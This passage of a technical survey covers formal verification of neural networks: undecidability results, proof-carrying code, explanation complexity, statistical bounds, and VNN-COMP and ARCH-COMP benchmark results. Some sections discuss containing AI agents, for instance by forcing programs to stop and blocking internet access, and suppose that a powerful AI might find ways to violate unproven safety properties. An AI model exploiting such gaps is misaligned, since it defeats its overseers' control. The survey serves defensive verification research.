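More importantly, Rice's theorem concerns a single procedure for all programs. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent engineers from proving something about one particular controller. It also allows a verifier that is sound for all programs, as long as the verifier sometimes answers "don't know".

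Melo and colleagues observe that the theorem also does not apply to a network of fixed size with finitely many possible inputs, because a computer could in principle test them all. But AI agents call a network repeatedly, feeding each output into the next input. Such a program may never stop, and if its memory can grow without limit, questions about its behaviour can become undecidable.

Alfonseca and colleagues argued that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent AI, because such a machine might run any program. CSER replied that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That reply has become harder to apply now that coding agents routinely write and run new programs. Engineers can still try to prove properties of the software around an agent without predicting what the agent will write. For example, they could try to prove that this software stops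 every program after ten minutes and blocks access to the internet.

Researchers still disagree about how much Rice's theorem matters for AI. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, built a separate mathematical framework for traits such as being contained or moral, and found that Rice's theorem cannot settle in general whether such traits are decidable. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) is more pessimistic and argues that generality conflicts with any lasting certificate of safety. That conflict is real for a certificate that must cover whatever a system may later become, but much weaker for one that covers a fixed version with a narrow specification.

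### Designing systems that can be proved safe

If proving things about arbitrary systems is impossible, engineers can restrict themselves to systems that come with proofs. Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, called for design methods that give high confidence in safety, and considered proof the best available technique. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, developed the idea using proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s. Each program comes with a proof that it meets its specification, and the computer runs the program only if the proof is valid.

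Checking a proof is easy, even though finding one can be very hard. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for the mathematical language Metamath that has only 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. The result doesn't depend on trusting whoever wrote the proof, so an AI could supply it. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this approach, because the computer may reject safe programs that lack a proof. A more practical problem is that some proofs may be too long to write down.

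Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs people deploy this way will generally not be neural networks, whose workings look too messy to verify. Networks would learn useful algorithms, and other AI tools would turn these into ordinary code. This might work well for a braking rule, but it is less clear what ordinary code for recognising a pedestrian would look like, or who would write its specification.

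Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems with a hard limit on the number of steps they can run. Such a system can read only a limited amount of input and has finitely many possible runs, so its properties are decidable. The properties of real computers are already decidable because their memory is finite, but Melo and colleagues point out that one megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, and say the step limit should leave closer to 2⁸⁰ possibilities. Even 2⁸⁰ is about 10²⁴, too many for a laptop to try one by one. A forced stop also doesn't make a system safe, since a program can do plenty of damage before its time runs out.

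### Machines that move and switch

A car's position and speed change continuously, but its controller switches between "brake" and "hold speed". Engineers call this combination a hybrid system. They want to know its reachable set, which contains every state it can reach from its starting states.

In the 1990s Thomas Henzinger and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for all hybrid systems, whether a given state is reachable. This is true even if every changing quantity is a clock and only one of the clocks can pause. The general reason is that a physical quantity can serve as a computer's memory. A system can store the number n as a length of 1/2ⁿ metres, halve the length to add one, and double it to subtract one. Two such counters are enough to run any program, so the question of what the system can reach includes Turing's question about stopping. (Undecidability also arises in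 some systems with an unlimited number of agents.)

No real sensor can measure a length of 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ metres, so the proof relies on a precision that no machine has. Some restricted classes of hybrid systems are decidable. For the rest, tools usually compute an over-approximation, a set somewhat larger than the reachable set, as some network verifiers do for outputs.

If the braking car starts 60 to 61 metres from the obstacle and holds a speed of 14 to 15 metres per second for a tenth of a second, it ends up between 58.5 and 59.6 metres away. A tool that stores only the ranges of distance and speed will include a car at 59.6 metres travelling at 15 metres per second, which is impossible because that car would have started 61.1 metres away. The extra states are harmless here, but over hundreds of steps they can accumulate until the computed set includes a crash that could never happen. Engineers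 can reduce such false alarms by splitting the starting states into smaller pieces, but this takes more computation.

### The cost of an explanation

Proved explanations have similar limits. A *sufficient reason* for a decision is a set of input features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal whose software rejects a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. Those two facts are a sufficient reason if they lead to rejection whatever else is in the paper.

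Barceló and colleagues asked how hard it is to answer such questions for different kinds of model. A perceptron adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input. "Fast" in the table means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

| Question about one decision | Perceptron | Decision tree | ReLU network |
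|---|---|---|---|
| Are these features a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | Fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Would changing at most k features alter the decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |

Checking a reason for a network's decision is coNP-complete because the verifier must rule out every counterexample, meaning any setting of the other features that changes the decision. Finding a small reason is harder still, because the computer must search among sets of features and rule out every counterexample for each set it considers. Problems with this two-level structure belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ, and most theorists think the hardest problems in that class are harder than anything in NP.

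For decision trees, finding the smallest sufficient reason for an output is NP-complete. This result is more surprising, since people often recommend trees because they are easy to read. A single path through a tree is easy to follow, and the features on it are a sufficient reason for the output, but some of them may be unnecessary.

An easier goal is to find an abductive explanation, which is a sufficient reason from which no feature can be removed, though a different, smaller sufficient reason may exist. A program can find one by starting with all the features and trying to remove each in turn, leaving a feature out if the rest still form a sufficient reason. This takes n checks for n features. Each check is fast for a decision tree, but for a neural network it is a full verification problem.

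Relaxing the guarantee can make the task harder. Because strict reasons often include nearly every feature, some researchers accept a reason that preserves the decision with, say, 95% probability. However, fixing one more feature can lower this probability, so removing features one at a time no longer works reliably. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, note that finding such a reason from which no features can be removed is NP-hard even for decision trees. They prove that explaining a model's overall behaviour is easier. If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, a computer can quickly find a minimal set of features that preserves the model's decisions on average, even for a neural network. That guarantee covers only the dataset, and it does not tell a supervisor why the car braked on one particular street.

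These results measure the work a computer must do, which may have little to do with human understanding. A perceptron with 10,000 weights counts as easy, but few people would learn much from reading it. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that most definitions of interpretability depend on people's judgement.

### A weaker guarantee from samples

When a network is too large to verify, engineers can still prove something about its average failure rate. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues recommend statistical guarantees for this reason in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023). They doubt that a perfect learned model exists for any real application.

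The best-known tool is an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Suppose a system fails with an unknown probability p, and engineers observe a failure rate q in n independent trials. The chance that q differs from p by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a tolerated chance of error δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an estimate within one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), ln 40 is about 3.689, and dividing by 0.0002 gives 18,445 trials. The formula doesn't include the size of the network, so the same number of trials is enough for 300 ReLUs or 300 billion. Reducing δ to one in a million raises the requirement only to about 72,500 trials, whereas just halving ε quadruples the number of trials.

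Hoeffding's bound is poorly suited to very rare failures. Using it to estimate a failure rate to within one in a million would take about 1.8 trillion trials at 95% confidence. By the rule of three, about three million trials are enough if none of them fails.

Like the rule of three, Hoeffding's bound assumes independent trials that resemble later use. Bensalem and colleagues call the probabilities of different inputs in actual use the *operational profile*. If the profile changes but no input becomes more than ten times as likely as before, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold, for example from 1% to 10%. If new inputs appear, the old sample gives no limit on the failure rate.

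### Proofs that exist and proofs that people have

Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue for insisting on proof. By the theorem, any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a computer's safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find.

If a finite computer with an exact specification is safe, a proof of its safety exists. But that proof may be a list of every possible state, which nobody could write down for a machine with a megabit of memory. Engineers who have failed to find a proof therefore don't know whether the system is unsafe or the proof is out of reach. Attackers may also struggle, because finding a counterexample is NP-hard in general, though they need only one.

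The argument also covers only what the axioms describe. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues complain in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that researchers mostly verify networks in isolation, although a system is safe only if all its parts and their interactions are.

Complexity theorems don't show how long a solver will take on a particular trained network, so researchers have to run a verifier to find out which networks it can handle. The networks in a yearly verification competition have between a few hundred and a few million parameters, according to Dolcetti and colleagues, while large language models can have hundreds of billions.

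## Experiments in proving properties of a trained network

Since Katz and colleagues tested their verifier Reluplex in 2017, researchers have timed verifiers on thousands of problems about trained networks. Problems that once took days now take seconds, and the best tools solve over 90% of the main problems in the field's annual competition. But most of those problems concern small networks or tiny changes to an input, and some tools give wrong answers.

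### Bounding the output

This example uses a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Two ReLUs compute h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the output is y = h₁ + h₂. The specification requires that y never exceed 2.5.

Interval bound propagation, the method that takes the least computation, tracks only the range of each number. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. The same is true of h₂, so y lies between 0 and 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification. To reach 4, both units would have to equal 2 at once, but h₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and h₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1. Computing interval bounds takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but in deep networks the bounds tend to get looser with every layer.

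Linear bounds are tighter because they keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Write z for the total that enters a ReLU. If z can be anything from −2 to 2, the ReLU's graph never rises above the straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so h ≤ z/2 + 1. Using this line for both units gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which is why the bound falls from 4 to 3. That still isn't enough to prove y ≤ 2.5.

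In a deeper network, the verifier also needs lower bounds, because a negative weight turns a lower bound on one unit into an upper bound on the next. For any α between 0 and 1, the line αz never rises above the ReLU, so h ≥ αz is a valid lower bound. In this network, α = 0 gives y ≥ 0, whereas α = 1 gives only y ≥ 2x₁ ≥ −2. A verifier called α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes step by step to tighten the final bound. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe it and six rival tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

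### Splitting into cases

The remaining slack comes from units that may be either on or off. *Branch and bound* removes it by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately:

- If the first unit is off, h₁ = 0, so y = h₂ ≤ 2.
- If the first unit is on and the second is off, y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.
- If both units are on, y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

So y never exceeds 2, which proves the specification. The bound is exact, because x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 give y = 2. If the specification had required y ≤ 1.5, that input would have been a counterexample.

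Two units have four on-off combinations, but three cases were enough here. When the first unit was off, the bound was already low enough without splitting on the second. Verifiers for larger networks depend on skipping cases this way, since the number of combinations doubles with each added unit.

Each case also gives the verifier a fact about the inputs that it can use to tighten its bounds. For example, 2x₁ + x₂ can be as large as 3 in general. But if the first unit is off, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, and since 2x₁ + x₂ = x₁ + (x₁ + x₂), it can't exceed 1. The β in α,β-CROWN stands for the multipliers that set how much each such fact contributes to a bound.

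Once a verifier has fixed every ReLU as on or off, the network is linear, so branch and bound always gives an answer for a ReLU network, given enough time. With smooth curves such as the sigmoid, splitting narrows the gap but may not close it. Some tools split the range of an input instead of splitting on a unit. In the two-unit network, cutting the range of x₂ at zero lowers the interval bound from 4 to 3 in both halves. Splitting inputs works best when there are few of them.

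Many tools look for a counterexample before attempting a proof. A common method, projected gradient descent, starts from an allowed input and repeatedly changes it slightly in the direction that brings the output closer to breaking the specification. If a step leaves the allowed range, the tool moves the input back to the nearest allowed point. At x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.1, both units are on and y = 2x₁, so a search starting there raises x₁ until it reaches 1.

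### The aircraft networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks as a more compact replacement for its table of scores. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It takes five numbers that describe the positions, headings and speeds of the aircraft and an intruder, and gives a score to each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right turns. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

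Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One was that a network must not output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Their tool, Reluplex, extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It temporarily allowed some ReLUs' inputs and outputs not to match, repaired them one at a time, and split into cases only when repairs kept failing.

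Later work checked four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. Kaulen and colleagues report that the original times ranged from seconds to days and that some runs never finished. In their 2025 competition, which had a time limit of 116 seconds per problem, three tools solved all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. One of them, nnenum, took between one and three seconds for most problems. α,β-CROWN typically took six to nine seconds, including about six seconds of startup.

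Faster hardware explains some of this improvement, but a drop from days to seconds is too large for hardware alone. Developers have also had years to tune their tools on the same 186 problems. The check is now a tutorial exercise for engineers, MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

The 47 counterexamples don't necessarily mean that aircraft would collide. One property requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower, and a network that violates it may only advise an unnecessary turn.

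### The 2025 competition

VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has taken place every year since 2020. Researchers propose benchmarks, which are sets of related problems, and the organisers run every tool on rented cloud computers of equal cost. In 2025 the regular track had 16 benchmarks, each with votes from at least half of the participants, and an extended track had nine. Eight teams entered and one withdrew, leaving seven ranked tools.

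A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time carries no penalty. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, which prevents the largest benchmarks from deciding the result.

The table shows the regular track. The organisers counted wrong answers twice, first under a strict rule that accepted a counterexample only if it violated the specification exactly, and then with a tolerance of one millionth. The other columns use the strict rule.

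| Tool | Score | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong (strict) | Wrong (with tolerance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 926 | 946 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 747 | 354 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 810 | 786 | 0 | 0 |
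| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 | 437 |

α,β-CROWN solved 95% of the 2,699 problems in the regular track. That figure overstates how easy verification is, because 1,080 of the problems came from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. All 124 problems that α,β-CROWN failed to solve involved image classifiers.

This was the tool's fifth win in a row. *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024) reports that the tool came first on all 21 benchmarks in 2024. Its developers proposed seven of the 25 benchmarks in 2025 and probably chose kinds of problem that interested them, but the tool did about as well on the benchmarks that others proposed.

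### Why parameter counts mislead

People often ask how large a network a verifier can handle. The 2025 results show that the number of parameters is a poor guide.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| Generators of images from a car's camera | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
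| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |

The largest network in the table, VGG16, has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all the VGG16 problems. Each problem is to determine whether small changes to an image can change its classification. In some of them only one pixel changes, so most of the network's units stay on or stay off whatever value that pixel takes, and α,β-CROWN has few units to split into on and off cases.

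The two-unit network shows the same effect. If x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.4 and 0.4, both units are always on, so y = 2x₁ ≤ 2 and the proof doesn't need to be split into cases. Verification is harder when many units can switch on or off within the allowed inputs. Transformers are harder still to verify because they contain multiplications and other operations that aren't piecewise linear.

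The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the time limit was about 20 minutes for each VGG16 problem and 100 seconds for each transformer problem. The transformer benchmark also excluded problems that simple linear bounds could solve.

Relusplitter provides better evidence by rewriting a network so that more of its units can switch while the network still computes the same function. On a mix of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved 171 of 220 problems. Some of the originals were ACAS Xu networks, on which α,β-CROWN had solved every problem. So the difficulty of verifying a network depends on both the function it computes and how that function is written as a network.

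*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty of verifying large networks to the memory that verifiers need, and proposes splitting the proof into a series of smaller ones.

### Networks trained to be easier to verify

Engineers can also change the training so that the finished network is easier to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that used six image classifiers trained this way. The most relevant measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no small change to the image alters the answer.

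One of the networks correctly classified 83.5% of images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. When every colour value could change by up to 2 levels out of 255, its certified accuracy was 66.0%. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 levels, classified 57.2% of images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Ordinary training easily gets above 90% on these images, so getting the guarantee means losing a lot of accuracy.

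Verification was slow even for these networks. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems. A wider version of the network with 83.5% accuracy reached 85.4%, but the verifier timed out on 14% of its problems instead of 7%, and the wider network's certified accuracy was only 60.3%.

### The 2026 competition

The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the regular track. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 problems, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. The judges marked one of its answers wrong.

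The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems, and the judges found no wrong answers. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whereas work on α,β-CROWN began in 2020. Vibecheck combines techniques from earlier tools, but its result suggests that writing a competitive verifier no longer takes years.

Another newcomer, SuperSimple, shows how much branch and bound contributes. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, deliberately kept it basic. It searches for a counterexample by projected gradient descent, then tries linear bounds, and stops if both fail. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. Counterexamples are often easy to find, but proving that none exist usually requires splitting the problem into smaller ones. The gap in proofs is somewhat exaggerated, because the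 designers of several benchmarks had removed problems that linear bounds could solve, and SuperSimple returned results on fewer benchmarks.

### Wrong answers

A verifier's worst mistake is to report a proof for a network that breaks its specification. The judges usually discover this only when another tool finds a counterexample, so some false proofs may go unnoticed. The published counts of wrong answers also include a less dangerous error, claimed counterexamples that failed the judges' check. In 2026, for example, the tool Agate had 955 wrong answers, and its developer attributed the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug.

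SobolBox treats a failed search for violations as proof that a property holds. It samples inputs and looks for the highest and lowest outputs near the most promising ones. Its developer describes the resulting proofs as unsound. On the sentence classifiers in 2025, the judges accepted 413 of its proofs under the tolerant rule and marked 403 of its answers wrong, so about half of its verdicts that a property held were false.

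Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, had 50 problems in 2025, each with a known counterexample deliberately hidden in the network. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 but falsely reported proofs for 12 other problems, and CORA found none and falsely reported 18 proofs. The developers of α,β-CROWN also proposed this benchmark, but the proofs are false regardless of who set the problems. The strict rule gave NeuralSAT and CORA points for these false proofs, while the tolerant rule penalised them.

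### Counterexamples that vanish

The two rules exist because Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke the specification on one computer but not on another. Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the format can't store 100,000,001, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different chips add a network's terms in different orders, so the same input can produce slightly different outputs.

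Such differences matter when an output is very close to the limit. Suppose a network's exact maximum is 2 and the specification requires y ≤ 2. The property holds, but one chip might compute 2.0000002, which would appear to violate it.

In 2025, a tolerance of one millionth moved NNV from first to last in the ranking on the CIFAR-100 images. NNV had 190 proofs under the strict rule, but 19 of those counted as wrong under the tolerant rule. Its developers say that one of their methods for larger networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may be part of the reason.

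Allowing a tolerance changes the property being checked, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another correctly finds an input that violates only the relaxed version. The 2026 rules therefore require a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. If the output misses the limit by no more than one ten-thousandth, the tool still gets its points, but the judges can't use that counterexample to reject another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise and acknowledge that borderline cases may still depend on the hardware.

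Rounding also affects the verifier. If it computes an upper bound of 2.4999999, the true bound might be slightly above 2.5. To avoid this error, a tool can round every upper bound up and every lower bound down. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Engineers can also leave a margin, for example by proving y ≤ 2.4 when they need y ≤ 2.5. The margin must be larger than any rounding error on the chip that will run the network.

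### Proofs that another program can check

When a verifier reports that no counterexample exists, users usually have to trust thousands of lines of its code. Some verifiers now write out a proof that a smaller, separate program can check.

For the two-unit network, such a proof would list the three cases and the inequality that gives y ≤ 2 in each. The checker would confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that each inequality follows from the network's weights. It wouldn't need the verifier's method for choosing where to split. Proofs for larger networks are similar but may contain a huge number of cases, each with multipliers that combine the linear constraints into a contradiction.

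Proof size is therefore a practical problem. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues removed unnecessary parts of such proofs in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026). This made the proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer.

VNN-COMP does not yet require tools to supply proofs, although the organisers list this as a long-term goal. Checking these proofs would catch false ones caused by errors in the verifier. It would also matter less who or what wrote the verifier, which is a greater benefit now that a coding agent can write one. A checked proof still can't show that the specification is correct, or that the aircraft carries the network that was verified.

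### Is robustness around a test image a safety property?

Many competition problems concern *local robustness*. The verifier takes one test image, allows every pixel value to change by a small amount, and tries to prove that the classification stays the same.

Critics can fairly object that proving a network's output stays the same under tiny pixel changes has little to do with safety. The next image from a car's camera will almost never be within one or two colour levels of a test image at every pixel. Rain, glare or a different viewing angle changes an image far more. A network can also be consistently wrong, for example by failing to recognise a pedestrian in every slightly altered version of a photograph.

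Some of the competition's own benchmarks support the objection. In MetaRoom, a robot's camera moves or turns, but typically by only a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree. For the sentence classifiers, a separate language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks a box that contains the numbers for several rewordings. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model.

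Local robustness is worth checking because a failure shows that an adversary, or even a little sensor noise, could change the network's answer. But thousands of local proofs don't guarantee how the network behaves on images between the regions they cover.

The objection doesn't apply to properties like those of ACAS Xu. These properties cover every state in a region with physical boundaries, such as all intruder positions within a certain range of distances and angles, and don't depend on test examples.

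The cersyve benchmark covers the whole state space of simple control tasks, within fixed limits. Each problem includes a controller, a model of the machine's motion and a trained network called a safety certificate, which marks some states as safe. The verifier must prove that every marked state satisfies the safety constraint and that the controller never takes the machine from a marked state to an unmarked one. For the imaginary braking car, the margin d − v²/12 plays the same role, since a car with a positive margin hasn't hit the obstacle and will still have a positive margin after the next decision. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six, and in 2026 three tools solved all 12.

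These networks have only two to six inputs and a few thousand parameters. To verify controllers that use camera images, some researchers add a generator, a second network that produces an image from a few numbers. In one benchmark, an aircraft steers along a taxiway by camera. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and passes an image to the controller. The verifier can then treat the two networks as one with four inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved all 60 problems in 2025. The specification describes positions and headings instead of pixels, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator can't produce images of puddles, for example, the proof doesn't apply to a wet taxiway.

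Even a perfect result on ACAS Xu would not prove that two aircraft stay apart, because each property concerns a single advisory. Whether the aircraft collide depends on a long series of advisories and on how both aircraft move in between. Sasaki et al., who report on a separate competition for networks that control machines, note that VNN-COMP focuses on networks outside such feedback loops.

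## Experiments in proving a network-controlled machine safe

A network can meet its own specification and still crash the car it controls. Suppose the braking car's network outputs "brake" whenever the margin is 0.1v or less, as specified, but the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond. At 20 metres per second, the car travels another 6 metres before it begins to slow, and it had at most 2 metres to spare. It hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second or more. A network can also violate its specification without causing harm, for example if it briefly steers a taxiing aircraft the wrong way but corrects the error in its next few outputs.

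A safety proof has to cover the *closed loop*, meaning the controller and the machine it steers. Each action changes the next observation, so the proof has to follow the equations of motion through many decisions. Researchers mostly do this by computing every state the machine can reach or by finding a boundary that the machine cannot cross.

### Computing the reachable set

Reachability analysis repeats a short calculation:

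1. Start with a set of states, such as every position within a metre of a taxiway's centre line.
2. Bound the network's outputs over that set, using bound propagation.
3. Put the states and outputs through the equations of motion, which gives a set containing every state possible one step later.
4. Repeat from the new set.

The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) calls the resulting sequence of sets a reachable tube. If no set in the tube contains an unsafe state, the machine is safe from every starting state for the steps the tube covers. Because the sets also include states the machine can't reach, a tube that contains an unsafe state does not prove the machine safe or unsafe.

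The excess can grow quickly. For example, suppose a controller moves a taxiing aircraft halfway back to the centre line each second, so that, ignoring heading, an offset of x metres becomes x − 0.5x. An aircraft that starts within 1 metre of the line is within about a millimetre of it after ten seconds. A tool that bounds the position and the correction separately puts the position between −1 and 1 and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5, so it computes a new position between −1.5 and 1.5. That range includes the case where an aircraft a metre to the right steers further right, which this controller never does. Every later step multiplies the range by 1.5 again. If the taxiway extends 8 metres to either side, the proof fails at the sixth step, and after ten steps the computed range extends 58 metres each way.

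Rotation causes a similar loss. The smallest upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees has sides 1.41 times as long as the square's. If a tool stores only upright boxes and the set turns by 45 degrees at each step, the box is 16 times as wide as the original square after eight steps, although the real set has made one full turn and is back where it began. Manganaris and colleagues blame this "wrapping effect" for the rapid loss of precision in early tools, which analysed the network and the physics in turn.

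Newer tools keep more information from one step to the next. In the taxiing example, a tool that records the correction as "minus half the position, give or take 0.01" computes a range that shrinks, and its errors never add up to more than 0.02 metres. Some tools replace boxes with slanted, many-sided shapes, and others approximate the network with a polynomial. Almost all can also split the starting set, but this takes much more computation as the number of state variables grows.

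*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) introduces CLIPPER, a verifier that treats several time steps as one large calculation and applies branch and bound to it. It can split the set of states in the middle of a run as well as at the start. In two tests with a fixed number of splits, this made the final set 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller.

### Boundaries that no motion crosses

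A *barrier certificate* does away with the step-by-step calculation. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions, given here as in Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*:

- B is zero or negative on every starting state.
- B is positive on every unsafe state.
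- Wherever B equals zero, the machine's motion makes B decrease.

The machine cannot get from a starting state to an unsafe one, because B would have to rise through zero on the way, and the third condition makes that impossible.

Suppose the taxiing aircraft drifts back towards the line at half a metre per second for every metre of its offset p. It starts within 1 metre of the line and must stay within 8. The function B = p² − 4 can be used to prove that it does. B is at most −3 at the start and at least 60 beyond 8 metres. At an offset of 2 metres, B is zero and changes at a rate of 2p × (−0.5p) = −p², or −4 per second. Since B is falling there, it can't become positive, so the aircraft never gets more than 2 metres from the line. This holds however long the aircraft taxis, whereas a reachable tube usually ends after a fixed number of steps.

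Finding B is the difficult part, and researchers increasingly train a network to serve as B. Training checks the three conditions only at sampled states, and the network may violate them elsewhere, so *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) stresses that a learned certificate must itself be verified. In the usual method, a verifier checks the conditions everywhere and adds any counterexample it finds to the training set. Training and verification repeat until the verifier finds no counterexample.

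Kranzlmüller and colleagues merged the two stages. Their training procedure passes whole sets of states through the network and penalises the worst value that any state in the set could produce. When the penalty reaches zero, the conditions are proven to hold everywhere, so the trained network needs no separate proof. They tried this on 13 systems with two to nine state variables, starting from ten random networks for each, and all 130 runs succeeded. Average times ranged from half a second to 19 seconds. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and checking, failed in five of 20 runs on the systems with six and eight variables. But on the system where the new method averaged 19 seconds, FOSSIL took only a tenth of a second.

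The machines in these experiments follow fixed equations, and B is the only network. If the controller is also a network, the verifier has to analyze both networks at once, as in the cersyve problems of the neural network competition.

### ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly "friendly competition" that compares tools without ranking them. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools in the category for network controllers did on 12 benchmarks, all simulated machines. The controllers have tens to hundreds of units, and most of the proofs cover one to ten seconds of motion.

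In the cruise-control benchmark, two cars travel at a little over 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres apart, when the one in front starts to brake at 2 metres per second squared. The network in the rear car has five layers of 20 units. Its inputs, received ten times a second, are the chosen cruising speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance and the relative speed, and its output is an acceleration. For five seconds, the distance must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 metres at the start. The tools compute ranges for the actual and required distances, and the proof succeeds if the two ranges never overlap. All four tools completed the proof, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds.

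The proof rules out a controller that speeds up at the wrong moment, but not one that fails to brake. By a rough calculation from the benchmark's equations, a car that ignored the braking and held its speed would still pass, because the gap would shrink only to about 67 metres even in the worst case. It would break the distance rule less than two seconds after the period the proof covers.

The other tasks varied much more in difficulty. The table gives results for three of the tools. The fourth, immrax, reported results for only five benchmarks.

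| Task | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | proved in 3.2 s | proved in 2.9 s | proved in 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | proved in 33 s | proved in 3,466 s | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | undecided | no result | undecided |
| Navigation, standard training | 6 s | proved in 412 s | proved in 135 s | not proved |
| Navigation, set-based training | 6 s | proved in 2.3 s | proved in 22 s | proved in 7.6 s |
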